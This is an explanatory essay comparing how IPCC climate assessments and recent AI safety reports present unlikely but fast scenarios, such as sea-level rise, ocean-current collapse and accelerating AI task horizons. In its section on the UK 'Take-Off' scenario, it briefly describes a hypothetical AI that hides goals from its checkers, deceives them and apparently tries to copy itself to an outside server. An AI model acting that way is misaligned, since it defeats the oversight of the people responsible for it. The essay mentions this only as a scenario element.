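# Reporting low-likelihood fast scenarios in climate and AI risk assessments

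## The reports and the terms they use

Governments often rely on scientific assessments, in which a group of experts reviews the existing research on a subject and tells policymakers what it supports. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Since 2024, international teams have written similar reports on artificial intelligence. In both fields, the experts report their main expectation, but they must also report outcomes that would matter greatly but seem unlikely or are poorly understood.

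In *Summary for Policymakers* (2021), Allan, Arias and colleagues estimated that global sea level will rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if greenhouse gas emissions stay very high. They called this the "likely" range, which in IPCC reports means a probability of at least 66%. They added that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out", because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets break up. For an engineer planning a sea wall that must last until 2100, preparing for 2 metres instead of 1 would mean a different project with a different budget.

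The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes a trend line for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal with little supervision. It tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Agents could finish software tasks about 80% of the time when the tasks took an expert 30 minutes, and that length had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. On that trend, agents would handle tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The same chapter also describes a 2030 in which AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, and another in which progress has stalled. Like the engineer, a minister deciding how quickly to build up an AI regulator has to plan for outcomes off the trend line, with little guidance on how much weight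 to give them.

### Who writes the assessments

The IPCC is a panel of governments, but scientists who volunteer their time write its reports. Experts and governments review the drafts over several rounds. Government delegates then approve the Summary for Policymakers, a short text, sentence by sentence. Allan and colleagues drafted the 2021 summary. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, describes that year's approval meeting, which ran online from 26 July to 6 August. Delegates argued over single words. Saudi Arabia, for example, objected to the claim that humans have "unequivocally" warmed the climate system. Delegates kept the idea but applied it to the "atmosphere, ocean and land" instead.

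The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A later draft goes to senior researchers, to nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers have full discretion over which comments to adopt and what the report includes, and no government approves the text.

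The UN General Assembly set up a third body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and first met in March 2026. They had about three months to write their *Preliminary Report*, which they released on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for a UN dialogue on AI governance. The members also had full discretion. They describe the text as a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Their next annual report is due in time for a second dialogue in May 2027.

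Bengio chairs one of the two AI bodies and co-chairs the other, several other researchers work on both, and the UN experts cite the Safety Report repeatedly. Agreement between the bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams.

### What approval and discretion do to an alarming finding

Line-by-line approval makes uncertain statements harder to keep. At the 2021 meeting, according to *Uncertainty*, the Saudi delegation regularly urged deleting text that the authors could not quantify or at least clarify, and its demands for numbers slowed the proceedings. A warning about ice sheets is easy to challenge this way because nobody has a good number for it. Germany instead asked why the authors had hedged statements it considered fact. The chapter's author suspects that IPCC scientists now attach more confidence wording to their findings partly because they expect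 these challenges.

Yet the same meeting approved the warning about 2 metres and a headline statement that low-likelihood outcomes such as ice-sheet collapse "cannot be ruled out and are part of risk assessment". Approval helps such findings, because a government that has accepted a sentence finds it awkward to dismiss it later. The best-known omission happened well before any delegate had a say. In the IPCC's 2007 report, the authors left the rapid flow of ice into the sea out of their sea-level assessment and merely noted that they had done so. IPCC guidance for the next report encouraged authors to describe the extremes that matter for managing risk.

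Bengio and colleagues had discretion over their report's content and published a scenario of human-level AI by 2030 without needing any diplomat's consent, but nobody has to accept it. They state in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government that supported the work, so a minister who dislikes a passage can treat it as the opinion of some academics.

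Discretion also means that no one is there to ask how likely a scenario is. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology" among possible long-term trajectories, with no date or probability. An IPCC plenary could have debated that line at length.

### The "least drama" argument

Some researchers think caution sets in earlier, while scientists are still weighing the evidence. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), argue that scientists value restraint, dispassion and moderation, and therefore demand more evidence for a surprising or alarming conclusion than for a less dramatic one. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". If they are right, an assessment can lean towards the less alarming answer even without government influence.

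As evidence, they compare old projections with what happened next. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but the measured rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice in 2007 fell well below the IPCC's worst case. The projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

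Brysse and colleagues acknowledge some counterexamples. The first IPCC report overpredicted warming, and its median projection for sea level was too high. The IPCC's wording on hurricanes was slightly stronger than that of a separate group of ten experts. They also acknowledge that they have few cases, that two of the main reviews they cite use much the same data, and that projections might lag behind a nonlinear climate for reasons unrelated to scientists' habits. So a run of low projections shows the direction of the errors, but the explanation from scientific culture remains a hypothesis about their cause.

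Other climate scientists reject the broader claim that their field got the pace wrong. After a New York Times opinion article made that claim, Science Feedback, a site on which scientists check media coverage, published a reply from Alexis Berg, a research associate at Harvard, who argued that climate scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. Berg was answering the newspaper article, not Brysse and colleagues, and the two positions conflict less than they first seem to. Brysse and colleagues themselves report that temperature projections have held up fairly well since the second IPCC report. The shortfalls were mostly in ice and sea level, where scientists understood the processes least. This pattern is worrying because extreme outcomes come from those same processes.

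The record for AI is short, but it contains at least one large miss in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues reported an expert forecast of even odds that AI would reach 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Five months later, the UN experts reported a best score of 88% on the benchmark's first three tiers. Outside forecasters supplied the 75% figure, so the miss isn't evidence that the Safety Report's writers were too cautious, but a reader who planned around the forecast was still about four years off.

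### Central projections, ranges and what lies beyond them

A *central projection* is the median or trend-based estimate that authors present as their main expectation, such as the seven-month doubling line. A *range* is an interval around such an estimate, ideally with a stated chance of containing the true outcome, like the 0.63 to 1.01 metres for sea level. A range without a stated chance is hard to use and can look narrower than it is. For example, the UN experts cite a doubling time of "four to seven months" for AI task length. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the length by about 11, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 64.

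The *tail* of a probability distribution is the part far from its centre, where outcomes are less likely. Warming above the IPCC's "very likely" range is an example. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, so there is up to a 10% chance that warming falls outside the range, either above or below it.

*Anchoring* means staying too close to the first or most prominent number when judging what may happen. Suppose an engineer reads a projection of 1.01 metres of sea-level rise, adds 20 centimetres to be safe and builds for 1.21 metres. This is anchoring because the engineer adjusted the printed figure without considering how ice behaves.

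Ordinary uncertainty can have a known size. Scientists cannot predict natural variation in global temperature far ahead, but they know that it usually moves a single year's temperature by about a quarter of a degree either way. *Deep uncertainty* means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. The IPCC's standard example is the instability of ice sheets, for which there is no agreed range of outcomes to plan around.

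A *fast scenario* describes a future, whatever its probability, in which change runs well ahead of the central projection. Bengio and colleagues include one written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI systems equal or outdo people at cognitive tasks by 2030 and work on their own towards broad goals, partly because AI coding assistants have contributed more and more to AI development.

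### Improbable, poorly understood, or left out

Readers easily merge three different judgements about an extreme outcome, and the difference affects what they should do about it.

An outcome is improbable when the evidence counts against it. For example, in 2021 Allan and colleagues judged, with medium confidence, that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a large system of ocean currents, will not collapse abruptly before 2100.

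An outcome is poorly understood when there is too little evidence to judge how likely it is. The same report gives no probability for runaway ice loss in Antarctica because the evidence was limited. This gives the engineer much less comfort than a finding that the ice loss is unlikely.

An outcome can fall outside a report's range for several reasons. A "likely" range can leave out as much as a third of the probability by design. Models may also lack a process that scientists are fairly sure about. Allan and colleagues had high confidence that thawing permafrost, wetlands and wildfires would add greenhouse gases that climate models did not yet fully include. Sometimes an outcome is left out only because of the report's mandate. The UN experts do not cover military AI because the General Assembly resolution that created their panel restricts them to civilian matters.

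The IPCC's terminology blurs the distinction between the first two judgements. Its term "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome" covers outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known", so someone who sees only the label will take an outcome of unknown probability to be unlikely.

Applying the label to AI would prejudge a live dispute, because experts disagree about whether fast progress is unlikely. The 2024 interim report already recorded support for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. In IPCC wording, those answers would be "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

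In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues call all four of the OECD's scenarios plausible, from stagnation to acceleration, and give none of them a probability. The UN experts went further. They wrote that progress was "potentially accelerating", included a chart in which time horizons had doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, and listed exponential acceleration among their ordinary long-term trajectories without describing it as unlikely. The pilot study's forecasts predate the Safety Report's evidence cutoff in December 2025. Calling a fast AI scenario "low-likelihood" on the basis of those forecasts means taking a side on a question that both AI assessments left open.

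## Defining a fast scenario and writing its storyline

People can't usefully argue about whether a fast scenario is unlikely until they have defined it. A team reporting an extreme outcome has to choose a measure, a threshold beyond which the outcome counts as extreme, and a date. It also has to explain how the world could get there. The IPCC did all of this for high warming in 2021, and its choices are easy to follow.

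### High warming, worked through

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that would result from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. *Technical Summary*, by Arias, Bellouin and colleagues, is the longer of the two summaries of the IPCC's 2021 report and puts the very likely range at 2–5 °C. Earlier IPCC reports had largely kept to the warming inside such ranges, but *Technical Summary* added Box TS.3 on what could happen above them.

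They start with what would have to be true for climate sensitivity to exceed 5 °C. At least one of two conditions would have to hold. The first is that aerosols from air pollution, tiny airborne particles that reflect sunlight, have hidden much of the warming so far, which would make the climate look less sensitive in the temperature record than it is. The second is that the pattern of warming across the sea surface will change in a way that amplifies later warming. Clouds would also have to amplify warming strongly, and reconstructions of ancient climates would have to be badly biased. Arias and colleagues rate each of these conditions as unlikely or very unlikely, but rule out none of them.

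The list is more useful than a bare warning because readers can see why the experts doubt the outcome and which findings ought to change their minds, such as better evidence that aerosols have cooled the planet more than scientists thought.

Several current climate models warm more than the IPCC considers very likely, and Arias and colleagues then used such models to describe the hotter world. They averaged five models whose warming came closest to the top of the very likely range, and separately five whose warming exceeded it. They mapped the results for 2081–2100 against 1995–2014, once for low emissions and once for very high emissions. So the measure is surface temperature, the threshold is the top of the published range, and the date is the end of the century.

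With very high emissions, the hot models warm most land outside the tropics, and parts of the Amazon, by more than 6 °C. The Arctic warms by more than 10 °C, about 30% above the best estimate. With low emissions, much of Eurasia and North America still warms by 2–3 °C, about 40% above the best estimate.

The low-emissions result matters for climate policy because it bears on the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. In the high-warming storyline, countries could stay within a budget that would likely hold warming to 2 °C and still see 2.5 °C or more.

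Rainfall is harder to describe in a storyline than temperature. The hot models show a larger area of drying and more places with strong increases in rain, but rainfall depends on winds as well as heat, so the hottest world is not necessarily the one in which rainfall changes most.

Arias and colleagues also sketch storylines that have little to do with climate sensitivity. Unexpected meltwater from Greenland might trigger a collapse of the Atlantic currents, which would shift the tropical rain belt south, dry out Europe and perhaps weaken the African and Asian monsoons. Several large volcanic eruptions, as have occurred in the past 2,500 years, could push the century's climate well away from the modelled paths.

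The maps draw on the hot models that research centres happened to build, so they do not show the limit of what is possible. Averaging five models also smooths out local extremes that a single model might show.

### Why leave the probability out?

Box TS.3 uses storylines, a method that climate scientists had advocated for several years. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) defines a storyline as a physically consistent sequence of past or plausible events. It assigns the sequence no prior probability, so a storyline is not a prediction. It examines the causes behind the events and whether those causes are plausible. The preface to the IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021) lists storylines among the report's key new topics. *Varieties of approaches to constructing Physical Climate Storylines* (Baldissera Pacchetti, Coulter and colleagues, 2024) reviews the different ways of building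 them.

One of Shepherd and colleagues' examples is a Swiss flood that nobody had forecast. On 8 October 2011 a cold front reached the Alps, and two days of northerly wind piled up snow. A warm front followed on 10 October, along with an atmospheric river, a narrow band of very moist air. Heavy rain fell on melting snow, and floods and mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. Some slopes received more than three times as much rain as the slopes facing them, because of a very local wind pattern that the forecasting models did not capture.

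To turn this past event into a future one, a scientist keeps the weather pattern and changes the climate around it. Warmer air would carry more moisture to the mountains. Such events would probably become rarer in autumn and more common in winter. Frozen winter ground would worsen the flooding because it sheds water instead of soaking it up, but colder snow would reduce the flooding because it takes longer to melt. The storyline shows which facts an engineer needs to find out, even though nobody knows how often the storm will occur.

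Shepherd and colleagues' most practical argument is that people tend to underrate the risk of events they have never lived through and overrate the risk of recent ones, which psychologists call availability bias. In 1995 a report for state and local government showed that a hurricane could flood New York's transport system, and it marked the subway station at South Ferry as high-risk. In 2009 New York opened a new station beside the old one, at almost the same elevation, for about $550 million and with no substantial flood defences. Hurricane Sandy flooded it, and it reopened only in 2017. Between the 1995 report and Sandy, other studies simulated flooding from specific imaginary storms, and these had some effect. The transit agency removed electrical signal equipment from tunnels that were likely to flood before Sandy hit, and most of the subway was running again within about a week instead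 of perhaps a month.

This evidence comes from a single city, and the result was mixed. Storylines helped to change a cheap emergency procedure but did not get anyone to pay for expensive flood defences such as a sea wall.

Storylines also let planners start from a weak point, such as a tunnel, and work backwards to the weather that would break it. They can replace misleading averages too. Storm tracks respond differently in different models, so the average over many models can show a weak change that no single model produced.

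Shepherd and colleagues acknowledge that people may see a storyline as just an anecdote. They respond that every step of a storyline has to obey physics. This requirement rules out impossible storylines but doesn't help a planner choose between two possible ones.

Also in 2018, Rowan Sutton, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, argued that the IPCC's physical science reports concentrated too much on what was most likely, although risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. In an invented example, a climate sensitivity near 3 °C has a 60% chance, one above 5 °C has a 5% chance, and the second would do 20 times as much damage. Multiplying chance by relative damage gives 0.6 for the expected case and 1.0 for the unlikely one. A report that covered only the expected case would leave out the larger part of the risk.

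Sutton's calculation needs a probability, but Shepherd and colleagues do not assign one in their method. In Box TS.3, Arias and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They rate the conditions for very high sensitivity in words but give no numerical probability for the storyline itself.

### Four futures for AI in 2030

The nearest AI equivalent to Box TS.3 is the set of four OECD scenarios in the 2026 Safety Report. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) bases them on published research, trend lines and interviews with nine experts, including Bengio. Each scenario includes a description of AI in 2030, a pathway and an older technology that followed a similar curve. The UK government published its own set in June 2026, and the two sets correspond roughly as follows.

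| Pace | OECD scenario | AI systems in 2030 (OECD) | Older technology (OECD) | UK scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Progress stalls | Quick at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off after 1960 | None |
| Slower | Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined work | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
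| On trend | Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long digital tasks | Moore's law for computer chips | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Faster | Progress accelerates | Equal to or better than people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 | Take-Off |

Hobbs and colleagues score AI on nine scales, from language to robotic intelligence, on which 5 is roughly human level. In their fast scenario, "progress accelerates", AI scores 5 on seven of the scales by 2030 and 4 on the two that concern physical work, up from 2s and 3s at the start. This gives the scenario a measure, a threshold and a date, although the scores are hypothetical and the OECD still labels the scales a beta version. When Bengio and colleagues summarised the scenarios, they kept the comparison with "human-level remote workers" but left out the scores.

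The pathway combines growing help from AI coding assistants, ever larger training runs and important new methods found by researchers. Hobbs and colleagues list the evidence for and against it, much as Box TS.3 lists its conditions. They point out in its favour that software developers already use AI widely and that AI systems have helped to improve the algorithms behind AI. Against it, they note that AI could not yet learn continuously and that a shortage of computing power or energy might delay experiments. They also cite a trial in which AI tools from early 2025 did not make expert programmers more productive, though other studies found gains.

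The comparison with DNA sequencing supports only part of this pathway. The cost of sequencing fell faster than an exponential trend because scientists invented new kinds of sequencing, which is a precedent for acceleration through new methods. But the pathway relies partly on AI designing its successors, which sequencing machines did not do.

The interviewed experts mostly expected performance to match the "progress slows" or "progress continues" scenarios, though they accepted that a wide range was plausible. The Safety Report's summary lists all four scenarios as plausible without mentioning which ones the experts mostly expected.

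### Where the date of the fast scenario comes from

Hobbs and colleagues also tied each scenario to the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In "progress continues", that length keeps doubling every seven months. In "progress slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in "progress accelerates" each takes 10% less time.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first takes 7 months, the next 6.3, the next about 5.7, and so on. Any number of doublings takes less than 7 ÷ 0.10 = 70 months in total, so the curve would pass any task length, whether a month or a century, in under six years. The limit would be about 23 months if each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, and about 233 months, or more than 19 years, if each took 3% less.

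The assumed speed-up largely determines when the scenario arrives. Hobbs and colleagues say this openly and describe the 10% as "relatively arbitrary". With 30% the scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3% in 2034. Even with no speed-up, it could arrive by 2037. The 2030 date therefore depends on an assumption rather than on evidence that AI will speed up its own development by a particular amount, and a reader who sees only "by 2030" cannot tell that.

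The calculation also stops at tasks of one month, because Hobbs and colleagues assume that task length is no longer a useful measure beyond that point. They count every minute of a calendar month, 43,830 in all, so a person working 40 hours a week would need more than four months to work that long. Such details can move a scenario's date by a year or more.

### The UK scenarios and "AI 2027"

Officials and outside experts wrote the five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) so that departments could test policies against them. The scenarios follow three trajectories. AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in the slowest, matches most people at most cognitive tasks in the middle one, and beats experts at virtually all of them in the fastest. Estimating likelihoods was outside the project's scope.

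For the first version, in 2023, the team picked five uncertain factors and imagined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five that were most varied and informative. The 2026 edition keeps this approach, adds labour displacement as a sixth factor, and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor.

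Even the lowest capability score in the UK set means AI substantially better than the systems of 2026, so the set has no equivalent of "progress stalls". In Slow Burn, for example, AI still writes nearly all code by 2030. AI matches people in the OECD's "fast" scenario but outperforms experts in the UK's. Hobbs and colleagues treat AI that far exceeds people as a variant of their fast scenario.

Take-Off is the British fast scenario. From 2029, automated AI research rapidly improves AI. The United States controls access to the best systems, China is close behind, and both race ahead with little concern for safety. The leading system has picked up hidden goals during training and deceives the people who check it. Unemployment rises above recession levels while the economy grows quickly.

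This scenario combines very capable AI with almost the worst possible security and international cooperation. The slower trajectories each have two scenarios, so a policymaker can see how the same technology could lead to different outcomes. The fastest has only one, so a policymaker cannot easily tell which problems come from the speed of progress and which from the arms race. A second fast scenario in which safety checks worked would help separate them.

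"AI 2027" comes closer to telling a single story. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. The scenario follows an invented American company whose AI systems take over first programming and then AI research, with much of the plot told month by month. Near the end, readers can choose between a version in which the AI race continues and one in which the developers slow down.

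Describing particular months forces writers to decide who knows what, who controls the computers and how a rival government reacts, which are questions a vague scenario lets them avoid. Readers can also check the story against events as they happen. But the date in the title makes it easy to mistake the story for a forecast that AI will transform the world in 2027. The group later explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. That distinction is easy to miss in a story with only one timeline.

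### Why detail makes a story feel likely

Suppose a storyline has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Each step seems likely, but the whole storyline has only about an 11% chance. Adding detail can only lower that figure or leave it unchanged.

Added detail often makes a storyline seem more likely to readers. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people, including professional forecasters, can judge a detailed sequence of events to be more likely than one event within it, although that is logically impossible. The details supply a cause, which makes the ending easier to imagine. The same tendency makes storylines good at holding attention and bad at conveying likelihood.

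Take-Off shows how quickly a storyline accumulates conditions. The American companies merge into a partnership with the government, China nationalises its AI industry, and a leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy itself to an outside server. None of these is necessary for AI to outperform experts by 2030, so the whole story must be less likely than that outcome.

Sceptical readers can make the opposite mistake of dismissing the entire scenario because they find the leaked memo far-fetched, although AI could reach the same level by many other routes. Rejecting one route should lower the probability of the outcome only by the amount that route contributed.

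Both mistakes are easier to avoid when the outcome is defined separately from the storyline. A team can first state the measure, threshold and date, then describe two or more routes to that outcome and mark the conditions that every route needs. Box TS.3 in Arias and colleagues comes close to this because it lists conditions instead of narrating events.

### When the worst case becomes the default

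In climate research, a pathway called RCP8.5 has already been misread in another way. It was the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that researchers prepared for the IPCC's fifth assessment. The number is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the atmosphere would trap by 2100. Its creators intended it as a high-end case for a world without climate policy, but many later studies called it "business as usual", as if it showed where the world was heading unless something changed.

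In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in a comment in Nature. They argued that RCP8.5 required an enormous expansion in coal use, while energy markets were moving in another direction, and that studies comparing it with a low-emissions future left out the more probable futures in between. They also worried that exaggerating the default makes the problem look harder to solve than it is and encourages people to give up. They still supported using high-end pathways to study extreme risks, but wanted scientists to label them as unlikely worst cases.

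Later that year Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway. They found that the world's total emissions since 2005 had tracked RCP8.5 more closely than the other three pathways, and argued that it remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. The pathways differ much more after 2050 than before it, so past totals are weak evidence about how much coal people will burn in the 2080s. Using RCP8.5 to assess flood risk in the 2040s does little harm, but calling it the expected climate of 2100 is hard to justify.

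The dispute also affects how to read Box TS.3. Its very-high-emissions maps use a newer pathway with the same energy figure, so they combine an unusually sensitive climate with emissions that many researchers consider improbable. The warming of more than 6 °C over land requires both. The low-emissions maps assume only the sensitive climate, so they show the risk from climate sensitivity more clearly.

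There are already signs of the same habit in AI planning. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios, it assumed high AI capability as a baseline. It tested its plans against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and left out the two slow scenarios. That is a reasonable way to find weak points under pressure, but if officials then used the same three scenarios to decide how many doctors to train, they would have no plan for a future in which AI advances slowly.

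A default scenario can also be too slow. Hobbs and colleagues, using information up to October 2025, tied the "progress continues" scenario to a doubling every seven months in the length of software tasks that the best AI can complete half the time. They put that length at 137 minutes, and the seven-month trend gives roughly four hours for February 2026. The Government Office for Science reports 12 hours for that month, up from about 4 minutes in March 2024. That works out at one doubling every three months, although an annex to the same document still gives the doubling time as about seven months. At the faster rate, anyone who picked "progress continues" as the safe middle was assuming a sharp slowdown.

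### Rewriting "accelerate dramatically"

Bengio and colleagues write in their executive summary that, by 2030, AI progress could plausibly "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. This claim is too vague for a minister to plan around, and nobody could later say whether it had come true. Turning it into a usable scenario requires a few decisions.

Defining a fast scenario starts with choosing a measure. The OECD's nine scales cover the widest range of abilities, but somebody has to judge each score. The Safety Report also cites a forecasting question about six years of progress happening in two. That question sets a threshold and a period, but the report's description gives no unit for "progress". Task length is a number, and researchers have measured it for several kinds of work, with the best data for software. Bengio and colleagues already use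 the software trend for their central projection, so using task length for the fast scenario too puts both on the same chart.

A 40-hour task (one working week) at an 80% success rate is a safer threshold than a month-long task. The tasks behind the trend line take only minutes to days, so a claim about months would go beyond what the test can measure.

Bengio and colleagues' trend starts at about 30 minutes near the end of 2025. Forty hours is 80 times as long, or 6.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach 40 hours in the late summer of 2029. At the 4.6-month pace that the UN experts charted, it would do so in the spring of 2028. A fast scenario should be clearly ahead of both, so June 2027 would be a suitable date. Reaching 40 hours by then would take a doubling about every 2.8 months, two and a half times as fast as the central projection.

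The sentence could then read: "In this scenario, by 30 June 2027 at least one AI system completes 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The central projection reaches this level in 2029." The storyline then lists the conditions for this scenario, as Box TS.3 does. AI tools would have to speed up real research as well as test tasks. Computing power for experiments would have to keep up with the number of ideas worth testing. New ideas would have to keep coming at that pace, although in many fields they become harder to find over time.

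The second sentence of the statement matters as much as the first. At the three-month pace that the Government Office for Science's figures imply, AI would reach 40 hours a few weeks after June 2027, provided that performance at the 50% and 80% success rates improves equally fast, as Hobbs and colleagues found it had. Reaching 40 hours in June 2027 would therefore be two years ahead of one published trend but almost exactly on time by another. Readers need the central projection beside the scenario to tell whether it describes a surprise or a continuation of the recent trend.

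## Rating the evidence separately from the likelihood

Readers want to know how probable a scenario is and how good the evidence is. Someone who has tossed a fair coin a thousand times can put the chance of heads at 50% on strong evidence, while someone with a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed might also say 50%, but only because they don't know which side it favors. If a report gives only "50%" in both cases, readers can't tell which estimate has strong evidence behind it.

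IPCC authors therefore rate the evidence and the likelihood separately. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues drafted the rules for this after a meeting in California in July 2010 and published them in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), the aim was to distinguish the two measures more clearly and to get all three IPCC working groups to apply them the same way.

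### The 2010 guidance, step by step

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people in a group tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay anchored on earlier versions. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before any discussion.

The authors then rate the evidence behind a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually strongest when several independent lines of good research agree. The authors also rate agreement as low, medium or high, and record their reasons in the chapter in what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a "traceable account".

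Next, they combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement go with higher confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams with the same pair of ratings may choose different levels. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, teams report only those two ratings, without a confidence level.

Only then do the authors consider a likelihood, and how far they go depends on what they know. If they cannot tell whether a quantity will rise or fall, they explain what it depends on and stop there. If they know the direction or the rough size of a change, they give their confidence in it. If they can work out a range, they attach a probability to it when possible. A probability for a single event normally requires high or very high confidence. The probability can come from statistics, models or expert judgement,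 and authors express it with these terms:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The categories overlap, so an outcome with a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Their boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, so they could not use it for the bent coin. They may leave out the confidence level when it is high or very high, so "very unlikely" without a confidence level means they trust their evidence.

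Authors sometimes adjust the likelihood to reflect their confidence in the evidence. In the summary of the Fifth Assessment, published in 2013, they took the range that covered the middle 90% of model results for future warming, but called it only "likely" because the models might share errors. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%. An engineer who sees it beside such a range can't tell how much of the remaining probability comes from the spread of model results and how much from doubts about the models.

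### Two sentences about one ocean current

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north. The water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Without this flow of heat, north-west Europe would be much colder.

The IPCC (2007) judged it very unlikely that the Atlantic overturning circulation would go through a large abrupt change this century. Its Fifth Assessment Report (2013) again called a collapse this century "very unlikely", but only "for the scenarios considered". The IPCC had low confidence in any assessment beyond 2100 and could not exclude a later collapse. Its 2019 special report on the ocean and the world's frozen regions kept "very unlikely" but gave it only medium confidence. In 2021, the IPCC's chapter on oceans and ice dropped the likelihood and instead expressed medium confidence that an abrupt collapse would not happen before 2100.

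None of the newest models showed an abrupt collapse this century, just as none had in 2007, but the authors had become less sure that this result meant much. Modellers may have tuned their models towards stability, and errors in simulated salt levels could make the circulation look too stable. The models left out meltwater from Greenland, and a new study of the underlying process suggested that even small changes in fresh water could trigger a collapse. These points greatly weakened the case against a collapse and added only slightly to the case for one.

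The 2013 and 2021 sentences are both easy to misread. Readers may take "very unlikely" in the 2013 report to mean that a collapse won't happen, but the term allows a chance of almost one in ten. The likelihood also applies only to this century and to the emissions scenarios the report covers.

Readers of the 2021 sentence may make a worse mistake, taking "medium confidence" to mean roughly even odds and concluding that the circulation has about a 50% chance of collapsing. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned against reading confidence as a probability. The 2021 sentence gives no probability, so it is compatible with either a 1% or a 20% chance of collapse.

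Some writers give a likelihood even though the IPCC dropped it in its 2021 report. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, says the IPCC calls a collapse before 2100 "unlikely", which on the IPCC's scale allows a chance of up to 33%. *InternAgent-1.5* (2026) includes a summary by an AI research agent that attributes the 2019 report's "very unlikely", with medium confidence, to the 2021 report as well.

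The word "abrupt" is also easy to miss. Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* that the IPCC uses it for changes that take less than about 30 years. In their models, a shutdown takes more than 50. The 2021 sentence would therefore still be correct if the circulation passed a point of no return this century and shut down gradually over the next.

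### What researchers have found since 2021

In February 2025 a team led by Jonathan Baker of the Met Office, the UK's weather service, published a reassuring result in Nature. The Atlantic overturning circulation weakened but did not completely collapse in any of the team's simulations, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water to the surface (Insurance Journal, 2025). RealClimate (2025), a blog by climate scientists, replied that some overturning always remains after a "shutdown" and that the Northern Hemisphere still cools massively. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a collapse.

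Drijfhout and colleagues avoided that problem by setting a threshold. They counted the northern circulation as shut down when its flow at the usual depth fell below 6 million cubic metres per second and almost no water moved north below the surface layer. For comparison, instruments measured a flow of about 16 million cubic metres per second after 2008. The team then examined 20 climate simulations that extended to 2300 or 2500.

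All nine models run with very high emissions reached a shutdown, as did two of the nine run with low emissions. One model was run 14 times with the same intermediate emissions, changing only the starting conditions, and 2 of those runs shut down. In every shutdown, the winter mixing that carries surface water downwards had collapsed first, by the middle of this century. Simulations that end in 2100 would not show most of these shutdowns.

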